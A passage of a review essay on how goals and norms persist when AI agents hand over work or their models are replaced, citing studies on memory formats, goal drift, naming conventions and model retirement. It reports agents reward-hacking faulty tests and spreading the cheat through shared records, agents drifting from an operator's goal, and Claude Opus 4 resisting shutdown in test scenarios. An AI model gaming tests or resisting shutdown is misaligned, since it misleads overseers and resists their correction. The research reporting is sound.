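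Larger commercial models show a similar pattern. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through programming tasks but always kept the code written so far. They measured how much of the gap in success rate between a weak and a strong model each kind of handoff closed.

| Handoff | With the full record | With only the code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, weak to strong | 47% | 64% |
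| GPT, weak to strong | 36% | 84% |
| Claude, strong to weak | 50% | 28% |
| GPT, strong to weak | 79% | 53% |

For the strong Claude model, discarding both the record and the code and starting again was cheaper and more successful than continuing with the full record. Naur gave similar advice to programmers who inherit a program after its original team has dissolved. The best format for a handover isn't always predictable from its direction, though. *AgentBaton* (2026) found that when a strong model hands over to a weaker one, the best format also depends on which strong model it is and how far the task has progressed.

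All these tests, like Liu's games, gave the new model its task directly, so they show whether habits and skill carry over but not whether a goal does.

### Notes, fixed fields and the original history

Full records eventually become too long to pass on, so agents write shorter ones. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, compared several formats using 48 invented work histories. They had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, turn each history into a memory store. Each model then answered 160 questions per history from its own store and from the other model's. The answers were random codes, so the models could not have learned them in training. Comparing each model's results from the two sources separates the effect of inheriting a store from the model's general ability.

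In one format, the models wrote free-text notes. In the other, they filled in fixed fields, such as "project A, deadline, Friday", that were the same for both models.

| Format | Model answering | Accuracy from its own store | Accuracy from the other's store | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% | −0.1 |
| Fixed fields | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% | 0.0 |
| Notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% | +9.9 |
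| Notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% | −13.3 |

Fixed fields moved between models almost unchanged. The effect of inheriting notes depended on which model had written them. Qwen took better notes, so Llama gained by inheriting them and Qwen lost by inheriting Llama's. In a preliminary trial, Qwen's notes had kept 86 percent of the necessary evidence and Llama's 65 percent. Goyal and Ray had planned to test the average effect of a swap in both directions, which showed no loss because the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out. A company replaces its model in only one direction, so the average would have been of little use to it.

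About 80 percent of the notes' shortfall from perfect accuracy came from the models leaving facts out or recording them incorrectly when they wrote the notes. Rewriting the notes in the new model's style didn't help.

It matters to keep the original history because a later model can't recover a deadline from notes that omit it. Goyal and Ray counted a repair as successful if it restored at least 90 percent of the accuracy the new model would have had with its own notes. Repairs that used only the old notes failed for all 48 histories. With the original history, Qwen repaired 34 of the 48, at a typical cost of about 76 cents each. Llama repaired none, because it reached its output limit every time. The Latin dictionary's editors likewise depend on the original texts for whatever the early readers didn't excerpt.

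An agent can also lose the ability to find things in its memory while the memory itself stays intact. Many agents search their memory with a separate model that converts text into numbers and looks for close matches. Replacing that model and converting the whole store with the new one raised accuracy by 11.9 points, but converting only half raised it by 5.0. In the half-converted store, the old and new numbers were not properly comparable, yet the system reported no error.

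Fixed fields look like the safest choice for facts, but Goyal and Ray designed theirs to suit their invented histories. Fields for deadlines and prices would leave out a project's purpose unless someone added a field for it. The test measured how well models recalled facts, so it cannot show whether a model that reads the right purpose would pursue it.

### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

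Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested directly whether agents keep a goal. An agent manages a simulated investment fund, and its system prompt gives it a goal, such as maximizing profit. Emails and news stories then push it toward a competing goal, such as cutting emissions, but it is never ordered to change. The profitable companies are not the low-emission ones, so the agent's purchases show which goal it is following.

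Arike and colleagues found that all four models they tested drifted from their goal to some degree, and that stating the goal more forcefully reduced the drift. To look for the cause, they had the agent pursue another goal temporarily before returning to its main one. When they replaced the temporary phase with a meaningless message of the same length, the agents drifted much less. When they kept the phase but replaced the agent's own replies with random text, drift rose with the number of such replies. Drift therefore seems to have come mainly from the examples of past behaviour in the record rather than from the distance from the instructions, though the researchers call this evidence suggestive.

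If examples cause drift, another agent's examples might also cause it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the steadiest of the four models, never bought the wrong shares after its own temporary phase but sometimes did after GPT-4o mini's. Most of these differences were too small to be statistically significant.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested the idea with newer models. They scored drift as

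0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right shares − money in the wrong shares) / total budget.

A fund with $80 million in the right shares and $20 million in the wrong ones scores 0.2, and one with everything in the wrong shares scores 1. The newer models scored almost exactly 0 when they worked alone for 30 rounds under pressure, while GPT-4o mini drifted. The researchers then had each model take over after a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted.

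Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further after taking over, even though the system prompt still gave the original goal word for word. Models that reason at length before acting resisted drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a harder version with a long temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 did. How well a model kept its goal when working alone was therefore a poor predictor of its behavior after a handoff.

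These scores may overstate how often a model adopted the wrong goal, because the successor inherited the fund's shares along with the record. In the harder version, many models put new money into the right shares but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, since the system prompt required agents to use the whole budget. It could also be a tendency to leave a predecessor's decisions in place. The prompt's wording explains some of it, since GPT-5-mini had trouble returning to the goal until the prompt made clear that the budget included shares the fund already held.

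The effect was also weaker in a second simulation, where agents ordered patients in an emergency room and had to put insured patients first. In the version with outside pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue leaves less room for error than managing a portfolio. All the models in both simulations date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may resist drift better. The newer models in this study already largely avoided the drift that the 2025 report's models showed when working alone.

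A model's own record can have the same effect. In another test, one model pursued profit for 15 rounds before researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to cutting emissions. GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually went on pursuing profit. This means that a deliberate correction can fail, though the same persistence might reassure an operator who wants an old goal to last.

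Asking an agent about its goal only sometimes showed whether it had drifted. Models that had drifted more in Arike and colleagues' runs were also more likely to name the wrong goal at the end. But Menon and colleagues often saw models identify the right goal and still not carry it out, and every model gave nearly the same answer to Kang and colleagues' opening question. An operator who has just replaced a model therefore needs to watch what the new model does when the old goal is inconvenient.

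### When the files dominate and when the model does

Files can strongly influence an agent's behaviour when the model stays the same. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) exchanged files between agents that ran on one model and had spent many hours socializing in a simulated world. Giving an agent another's persona moved its behaviour about 60 percent of the way toward that agent's, and giving it the other's accumulated memories moved it slightly farther.

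When the model changes, a file seems to matter most if it contains something the new model could not have known or would not have done by default. Models could not have learned the random codes in the fixed fields from training, so accuracy there depended on the file and on each model's ability to read it. A record full of long search queries gave the small model examples of a way of working it rarely used by itself. But GLM followed the rules 94 percent of the time without persona instructions, so the persona could add little. This agrees with Chen's finding that general norms survived compaction much better than company rules.

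Length and detail probably matter too. A persona states a principle in a few words, whereas a record of 30 rounds shows the agent repeatedly acting in a particular way. When a one-line goal conflicts with a long record, which one the agent follows depends on the model. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B resolved the same conflict differently. A model's general obedience to the system prompt doesn't predict the outcome well. Qwen3-235B was among the better models at following the system prompt over a contradictory user message, yet it was also among those most influenced by an inherited record.

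An operator therefore has reasons both to keep a predecessor's full record and to keep it away from the successor. As a compromise, the operator could store the record for repairs and start the new model with the exact goal and its limits, the facts in fixed fields, and a summary of the work so far. A weak successor might also need examples of a stronger predecessor's work. None of these studies tested that combination. A fair test would have to include a predecessor that had drifted from its goal, because its summary might describe the wrong goal as the right one.

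## Norms and shared records in populations of AI agents

When many agents work side by side, a new agent can learn from the others as well as from its predecessor's files. A practice might then survive even if it appeared in no instructions. This would resemble culture in a human organization, where new members pick up the group's shared norms.

Similar behaviour isn't enough to show that agents learned a norm from each other. Suppose fifty copies of one model run a help desk and all apologize before answering. The operator adds another copy, and it apologizes too. It may have learned this from the others, or it may already have had the habit, since all the copies have the same weights. This is an extreme form of the self-selection problem that Felin and Foss raised about firms.

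*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes three checks for norms that need no assumptions about what agents think. First, the members' behaviour must become more alike. Second, this similarity should depend, now or in the past, on members being able to reward or punish each other. Third, if researchers restart the group many times under similar conditions, it should sometimes settle on a different behaviour. For example, a survey of over 300 Indian villages found that nearly everyone within a village split harvests between landowner and labourer on the same terms, but that the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall.

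Similarly, simple pricing algorithms in a simulated market learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts with temporary price wars. Over 1,000 runs with identical settings, they settled on a range of prices. But if copies of a language model reach the same result in every run, that result may only reflect what the copies have in common.

### Agreeing on a name

Most of the evidence on conventions among AI agents comes from the *naming game*. In each round, two agents each propose a name without conferring, and they score if the names match. Groups of people come to agree on one name even though nobody sees the whole group. Researchers can then add a committed minority that always proposes the same alternative name. In a 2018 experiment with people, such a minority overturned the convention once it made up between 21 and 25 percent of the group.

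Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli reported in 2025 that groups of language-model agents also form conventions and that committed minorities can overturn them. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the game with twelve small open-weight models, using groups of 24 agents that remembered their last five rounds. Ten of the models usually formed a convention. The table shows how large a minority was needed to overturn the convention in at least half the runs, for the eleven models tested for this.

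| Minority needed | Models |
|---|---|
| 20% | Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-14B |
| 30% | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B |
| 40% | Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3 mini |
| More than 40%, if any | Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B |
| No convention to overturn | Qwen1.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B |

Bin Tareaf points out that no model fell within the human range, but the two that tipped at 20 percent came very close, since 20 percent of 24 agents is about five and 25 percent is six. The differences between models are more striking. Even within the Qwen3 family, the share of agents needed to tip the group did not rise or fall steadily with model size.

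In five of the models, the agents matched in every one of the first twenty rounds, always on the first name in the list. All the agents had seen the ten names in the same order, so they could agree without learning anything from each other. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own random order, these five models needed between 75 and 129 rounds to establish a convention, up from 50, the minimum the test could detect. A standard simulation of the game without language models typically takes about 2,000 rounds. Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents do negotiate, but start with a shared preference for certain names.

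This preference could also affect the tipping results. If every agent already prefers the established name, a minority has to overcome that preference as well as the convention. The two models that never tipped may therefore have had a stronger preference rather than a stronger culture.

A shared preference can't explain every convention. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) used letters as names. They asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to choose one 2,000 times with no history, and its choices were close to even. They then put 16 agents in networks where each could play with only three neighbours. In the more centralized networks, groups often kept several competing conventions. The agents all ran on the same model, so its weights alone can't explain why they settled on different letters. Their choices fitted a simple rule of picking whatever their partners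 had recently picked.

Groups of AI agents can choose some names more often than others even when individual agents begin without a bias. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli noted this in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), which answered critics who suspected that the models were reproducing experiments they had read about. One possible explanation is that agents switch to one name more readily than to another after a failed round. Such a tendency would come from the model and not from the group's history, but asking a single agent for its favourite name would not reveal it.

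*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes simulations with language models as "emerging but still unreliable". Bin Tareaf's results support that caution, since they show that a small change in presentation can change the outcome. Phi-3 formed conventions in 90 percent of runs when its persona was written as a sentence, but in none when the same persona was put in a table.

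### What a fixed group leaves untested

In all these naming games, the same agents play from start to finish, so the results don't show whether a newcomer would adopt the group's name or whether the name would survive after everyone who settled on it had left. A convention that matched the model's own bias would probably survive, but its survival would be little evidence of transmission, as with the dark-room groups that never had a planted member.

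A more informative experiment would begin after a minority had caused a group of agents to switch from its preferred name to another. Researchers would remove the minority, replace the remaining agents one at a time, and see how long the new name lasted. Using a different model for the replacements would also test whether the convention depended on shared training.

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) simulates agents that harvest a shared resource, which collapses if they take too much. Agents can punish each other at a cost to themselves, and after each round they propose and vote on a written norm for the group. The program sends the winning text to every agent word for word, so the norm doesn't depend on any agent's memory. An agent that runs out of resources leaves, and the researchers count the first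 such loss as a collapse. But no one replaces the agents that leave, so no newcomer ever receives a norm it had no part in choosing.

### A population with births and deaths

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulation that replaces its members. Twenty agents start on a grid where they must find food to survive. They can talk to agents nearby, give or steal energy, and produce offspring with slightly altered personality settings. No agent lives longer than 100 steps. Agents can also leave written notes, called artefacts, that later agents can read, edit or destroy.

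The main comparison is between five runs in which agents could read the notes and five in which they could write notes but never see them again.

| Average per run | Readable notes | Unreadable notes |
|---|---|---|
| Steps before the run ended | 1,671 | 2,251 |
| Notes written per agent | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Longest chain of notes based on earlier notes | 175 | 51 |

In a run of 1,671 steps, every member is replaced at least sixteen times. Shared records didn't help the group survive. Populations that couldn't read notes lasted longer, perhaps because their agents had less to think about. But the records did let agents build on earlier work. In one run, an agent left markers to find its way around the grid, and other agents later used them to look for food.

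Agents that couldn't read notes could still remember ones they had written themselves or learn about others from messages, which may explain some of the 51 links in their runs. The model that traced the chains may also have linked notes that were merely similar. Some of the 175 links in the other runs presumably arose in these ways too, so the difference between the two figures is a better measure of what reading added than the 175 alone.

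The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to infer which notes descended from which, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label social behaviour in the agents' logs and then check its own labels. Most of the findings about norms and institutions therefore depend on how these models interpreted the text. Sonnet applied the label "cultural norms" most often per community in the runs with unreadable notes, though it found the least collective memory there. This result is especially hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that agents spread norms by talking but couldn't make them last, which is possible, but the number of labels doesn't measure how long any norm lasted.

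Other findings depend less on interpretation. In the action logs, agents took energy from each other far more often when they couldn't read notes. The researchers also report that 41 percent of agents in a note's own community read it, compared with 6 percent of those outside. The comparison is partly circular, because they had identified communities from contacts that included exchanging notes.

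Shared training may well explain some of what looks like culture here. All the agents ran on the same DeepSeek model. At the first step, before another agent could have taught it to, one announced that it was "here to explore and cooperate". Newborn agents introduced themselves in nearly the same words. The researchers themselves attribute the agents' general cooperativeness to the way developers train such models.

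Late in one run, a note ordered all agents to report to a certain location. Other notes then called for independence, and 187 steps after the first order, another note again demanded obedience. No agent could have lived through the whole dispute. Later agents may have continued it because they read the earlier notes, but the same model could also have written similar orders and manifestos without reading any. The notes also can't be compared with a founding goal, because the standard prompt told agents they had "no set goal".

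### Cheating that spreads

A group can also pass on a habit that its instructions forbid. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. An honest agent could either report the fault or submit code that failed the test. The instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that recognized the test and returned the expected answer.

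In Vaid's experiments, 7 percent of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. In many of the experiments, a new agent read the record of an earlier team, much as a recruit learns from the files how people really do the job.

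The mark of acceptance affected copying, as expected if the agents were following a norm. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. But 68 percent is still high, and in networks of 256 agents the cheat spread without any marks. Agents may also have copied the cheat because it was the only example of code that passed, in which case they learned a method from the group without learning that the group approved of it.

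The habit carried over to new work only under some conditions. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record:

| Who solved the second problem | Cheated after an accepted cheat on the first | Cheated after an empty record on the first |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent, in the same conversation | 70% | 32% |
| A fresh agent with the first agent's notes | 39% | 32% |

Each group had 168 agents, so the gap in the second row could easily be due to chance. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The habit therefore seems to have lasted mainly while agents could see the cheat or remember their own part in it. An operator who replaced the agents but kept the shared record could still pass the habit on to the new ones.

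Not every model adopted the cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. A newcomer's training thus partly determines whether it adopts a group's bad habit, as Chen found for general norms after compaction. A warning from an honest agent in the team's chat also reduced cheating, from 54 of 84 agents to 18, when the record didn't mark the cheat as accepted. In a separate test where the record did mark it as accepted, 82 percent still cheated after a warning.

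These experiments don't show whether cheating would outlast the agents that began it. In the large networks, the planted cheater stayed and cheated in every round, whereas Jacobs and Campbell removed their planted members.

### Exchanging personas and memories

An agent that has spent time in a group has its own memory of what happened there, and researchers can give that memory to another agent. Alisch and colleagues studied a simulated world of fifty agents with different personas, all running on one Qwen model. The agents had no task and could post publicly, send private messages or join group chats. The researchers ran this world ten times from the same starting point.

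Of 37 measures of the agents' social structure, such as how many contacts turned into lasting partnerships, 32 were stable across the ten runs. Some pairs of agents also became regular partners in several runs, more often than their general sociability would predict. Using a different model or set of personas changed the networks considerably. These results suggest that the model and personas determined much of the structure, though the study measured only who talked to whom, not whether the agents developed customs.

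Alisch and colleagues tested whether persona or memory drives behaviour by swapping personas and memories between an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona and twenty ordinary agents. Persona and memory had similar effects on the agents' answers to a set of personality tests. When the researchers restarted the agents' world with two agents' memories and conversations swapped, each behaved like the other from its next turn, even though it kept its own persona.

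The two effects overlap because the authoritarian agent wrote its own memory. Its persona influenced what it did, what it recorded and how it described other agents, so a recipient of the memory also received some of the persona. All twenty exchanges involved the same character, and the results might be weaker for a less extreme one. Still, an operator who gives a new agent its predecessor's memory should expect to pass on some of the predecessor's manner along with its knowledge of the group.

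## How staff turnover differs from replacing a model

A memory file that passes on its writer's manner works partly like an apprenticeship. Other ways that organizations pass on their habits also have AI counterparts, though these work by different means. Canhui Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, calls groups of agents a "partial organizational analogue". Like firms, they divide up work, hand over unfinished jobs and repeat routines. But agents have no employment, professional identity or status to defend. Prompts, memory, tools and permissions maintain their patterns of work instead.

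| In an organization | Nearest AI counterpart | Shared function | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuals | System prompts | State goals and rules | Colleagues explain a manual to newcomers. A new model may have only its own reading of the prompt. |
| Archives | Memory stores | Keep facts and past decisions | Clerks mostly leave old papers alone. Agents may summarize or overwrite their records. |
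| Habits | Trained dispositions | Produce behaviour without an instruction | Staff form habits at work. Developers train dispositions into a model beforehand, and daily work doesn't change them. |
| Recruitment | Model choice | Decides which dispositions come in | Managers choose a different person for each post. An operator can fill every post with the same model. |
| Apprenticeship | Inherited histories | Teach by example | A master corrects the apprentice's attempts. A record can't respond. |

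Some developers deliberately use examples to show a model the intended manner. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, an agent that receives eleven written values, along with sample replies from its earlier sessions. A new model can imitate the samples at once. But it might copy Ada's sentence length and miss its readiness to admit mistakes, and no experienced colleague would be there to notice.

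### A few at a time or all at once

Suppose a group of 20 people replaces four members each year. The four newcomers work among 16 people who already know how things are done. If people leave at random, about seven of the original members remain after five years and about two after ten. Someone who joins in the tenth year may never work closely with either of them, but can learn from people who did.

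An operator can switch 20 agents to a new model in an afternoon, which leaves no incumbents, only 20 newcomers and their predecessors' records. The car plant's second shift is a similar human case, but the first shift and the engineers were still at the plant.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose any newcomer has a 10 percent chance of misreading an ambiguous instruction in the group's rules. The table is based on the assumption that people err independently and that copies of a model always err together.

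| Change in the group | Average number who misread the rule | Chance that most members misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Four recruits join 16 incumbents | 0.4 | 0 |
| Twenty recruits replace everyone | 2 | Less than one in a million |
| Twenty agents switch to one new model | 2 | 10% |

Forest rangers from similar schools would probably misread some rules in the same way, and copies of a model can disagree when their contexts differ. Shared errors are a particular problem because they weaken checking. If one agent misreads a rule, a reviewer that runs on the same model may well approve the mistake. Canhui Liu warns that groups of agents that share a model can "manufacture consensus", so their agreement may add no evidence that they are right.

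Uniformity also has an advantage, because it lets an operator test and instruct copies in ways that no personnel department can with recruits. An operator who tests one copy on a thousand dilemmas has largely tested all 20, and correcting one sentence in a shared prompt changes the instructions for all of them.

### Running the old model again

Operators can copy an agent's files exactly. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* describes moving an agent from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code. Comparing hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents, confirmed that the agent's identity and memory files had arrived unchanged.

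An organization can't bring back its staff of 1995 as they were then, but an operator may be able to run an old model on its old files and give it the same awkward case as its successor. This comparison would show directly whether the two models pursue a goal in the same way, though the old model could have misunderstood the goal.

The opportunity lasts only while the developer keeps the old model running. In *Model deprecations*, as it stood in late November 2026, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail. The listed models that Anthropic retired in 2026 had lasted 12 to 25 months, judging by the dates in their names. At that pace, agents working on a project as old as the Latin dictionary would have gone through about 60 to 130 models by now.

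OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three for specialized versions, unless safety or compliance requires a faster change. Some customers may be able to pay for continued access. The company also set November 30, 2026 as the closing date for a service that stored reusable prompts, and told customers to move the text into their own code. Fine-tuned models, which customers have trained further on their own examples, shut down with the model they were built on. Customers can't transfer the effects of that training to another model the way they can copy a prompt.

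A company can retire a model without deleting it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models when it retires them and record any preferences they express about future models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called these steps "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs". OpenAI's retirement policy doesn't mention preserving weights.

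Stored weights are of little use to an operator who can't run them. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, and to developers on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* makes no similar promise for other models, because the cost grows roughly in line with the number of models the company serves. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers after users complained (Willison, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026 but kept it available to developers, whose access is due to end in January 2027.

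Both companies advise customers to test a replacement before switching. OpenAI suggests running representative requests on the old and new models and comparing their output, speed and cost. This should reveal lost know-how more reliably than a lost goal, unless some of the requests make the goal inconvenient to pursue.

### Replacing agents in stages

An operator with 60 days' notice could replace four of 20 agents every 12 days. Agents on the old model could then review the new agents' work, and people could examine disagreements while both models were still running. But the old agents might pass on bad habits, as happened in the experiments on inherited records and cheating.

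Staged replacement is also limited because a new model keeps a correction only if someone saves it in a prompt, a memory store or code, whereas a clerk whom colleagues have corrected ten times usually remembers the lesson after those colleagues leave. The period when old and new models overlap is therefore useful mainly for finding out what to write down. If the operator saves nothing, staging only delays the full replacement.

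Another option is to use several models permanently. Canhui Liu argues that adding agents to a debate helps little unless they draw on independent models, tools or evidence. If 20 agents were split evenly among four models, replacing one model would change only five agents, and the other 15 might catch the new model's mistakes. But the models would interpret the same instructions differently every day, not only after a replacement. They might also share some errors, since developers train them on much of the same text. A mixed group is therefore better suited to decisions where a shared mistake would do serious harm than to work that needs a uniform style.

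### Goals that arrive with the model

The Forest Service could rely on forestry schools to teach its recruits some of the right values, and developers do something similar for agents. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude according to a written constitution that describes a character and a set of values (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026, *Where is the Mind?*). An agent can therefore arrive with goals that nobody in the organization taught it. If these match the organization's goals, those goals can survive a careless handover.

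They can also hide a gap in the organization's instructions. Suppose a charity's fundraising agents never pressure elderly donors. Nobody has written a rule against it because the old model wouldn't do it anyway. The next model is more willing, and the charity has no rule to give it. The economists' suggestion that groups write down least about what everyone accepts applies here too, except that these agents agreed because they had the same weights.

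Agents have no careers, so they may have no exact counterpart to a routine that works as a truce between people with conflicting interests. An agent told to cut costs may compromise with one told to improve quality, but neither has a bonus or a department to protect. The conflicting interests may instead belong to the people around them. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* that management sets a firm's goals, while users or providers set an agent system's goals. A hospital and its software supplier, for example, might want different things from the same agents. Any truce between them could last through many model replacements, until their contract ends.

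AI agents may also have a stake in their replacement. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4, in fictional test scenarios, argued for its continued existence, especially when its replacement would not share its values. When it had no other option, it sometimes took harmful actions to avoid shutdown. Fiora Starlight argues in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (2026) that many older Claude models are strongly averse to retirement. Newer ones are less averse, but Starlight suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic.

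These statements are hard to interpret because training influences what a model says about itself, and Anthropic concedes that the interview setting can bias the answers. The test behaviour matters for handovers whether or not it reflects real preferences, because an operator needs a departing agent to write an honest note. Nelson and Winter similarly thought training a successor worked better when the person leaving wanted the successor to do well.

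### What has to persist

Under the view in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, the charity has the same agents after the change of model, provided their identity, memory and code continue. The paper's best argument is based on how people use a long-lived agent. The model, the server and the chat application may all change at different times, while the user still deals with one agent that remembers its commitments and finishes its tasks.

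Behaviour alone can't identify that agent either. If someone copies its files to two servers, both copies will behave alike, but only one should send the payment. The design therefore requires a recorded line of descent and permission to continue, and it blocks the old copy before the new one may act. These checks establish who may act for the agent, but the design's developers don't claim that the agent will act as before. In Peter French's account, a corporation similarly keeps its identity through its rules and offices.

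Beckmann and Butlin present the best argument for the opposite view, that an agent's identity depends partly on its model. As a language model processes text, it stores internal representations of each word or part of a word, and later steps draw on them directly. In Llama 3 70B, a model far smaller than the leading ones, the step after the first 100 words or word parts draws on their representations through 64,000 connections, each carrying 128 numbers. Beckmann and Butlin argue that these connections carry much more information than the transcript and link the stages of a conversation somewhat as memory links the stages of a person's life. A replacement model receives the transcript but not the old representations, so on this view any mind in the conversation ends when the model changes. The philosopher David Chalmers disagrees and identifies the individual with the whole thread of conversation,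 even when several models continue it in turn.

The argument from internal connections may apply too broadly. These connections also stop when a conversation ends, so a new session of the same model would be a new mind too, and a long-lived agent would have had hundreds of minds before anyone replaced its model. Beckmann and Butlin also consider a view that avoids this by grouping together all the occasions on which one model adopts the same persona, but they regard the evidence for it as preliminary.

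*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes Paul, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. After the first call, a software fault caused its harness to drop the text that defined Paul but keep the conversation history. The agent then mostly identified itself as Claude. This case supports both the view that an agent's identity depends on its files and the view that it depends on the model, because losing the text removed the persona but the identity that replaced it came from the model.

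A familiar manner doesn't settle the question either. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, compares an AI system's recognizable character to a guitarist's style, which another player can reproduce. Asking the agent doesn't settle it, because the answer can depend on how the agent was trained. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained one version of each model to identify with its weights alone and another to identify with its weights, tools and memory together. In four of five models, the version trained to identify with all three objected less often to the deletion of its weights.

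Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, take a position between the two views. They argue that changing an agent's model mostly preserves its memories and commitments but can alter how it uses them. In their example, an agent still says it likes chocolate after moving to a new model, but no longer chooses it. They propose giving an agent a commitment during its work, then testing whether it keeps the commitment when no current instruction requires it and keeping it means giving something up. Repeating the test after a change of model would show whether the commitment still guides the agent's choices. For an organization that wants its goals to last, this is the most useful of the three approaches because it doesn't require deciding first whether the agent has a mind.

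### Rules that belong to the organization

Several proposals apply organization theory to AI collectives by attaching rules to the organization instead of to any agent. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared store of individual rules drawn from manuals and policies. Each entry records when the rule applies, what to do, why the rule exists and which document it came from. If a firm lowers the largest invoice discrepancy it accepts from €250 to €100, one edit updates the rule for every agent. A mistaken edit would also reach every agent, so the design requires people to approve changes.

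*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on the work of Nelson and Winter and of Feldman and Pentland. It describes a system in which agents that build software together propose rules after repeated problems, such as requiring a second agent to review any change to a shared interface. Once the team adopts a rule, the system applies it to whichever agent holds the relevant role, including a newcomer with an empty memory.

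Du and colleagues gave such rules to new teams working on new products. The teams' programs scored 25.4 percent for correct behaviour without the rules, 34.6 percent with the rules as text, and 41.2 percent when the software also applied them. All the new teams ran on the same model, so the results show that rules can help new members, but not that they still help after the model is replaced. Most of the rules that lasted were about reviewing, releasing and checking work, so they pass on know-how more than goals.

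Written lessons may also influence what a group of agents tries to become. *Frontier Autolab* (2026) simulated four firms run by language models through fifty years of technological change. Each firm kept its lessons in a playbook. Three firms wrote mainly about markets and started again with a new business at every transition. The fourth wrote only about how to test ideas. It kept its name for six eras and changed its business three times, each time extending the same method. This resembles imprinting, with a document in place of the founder. But the playbooks may have reflected paths the firms were already on. An experimenter could test this by giving one firm another's playbook at the start.
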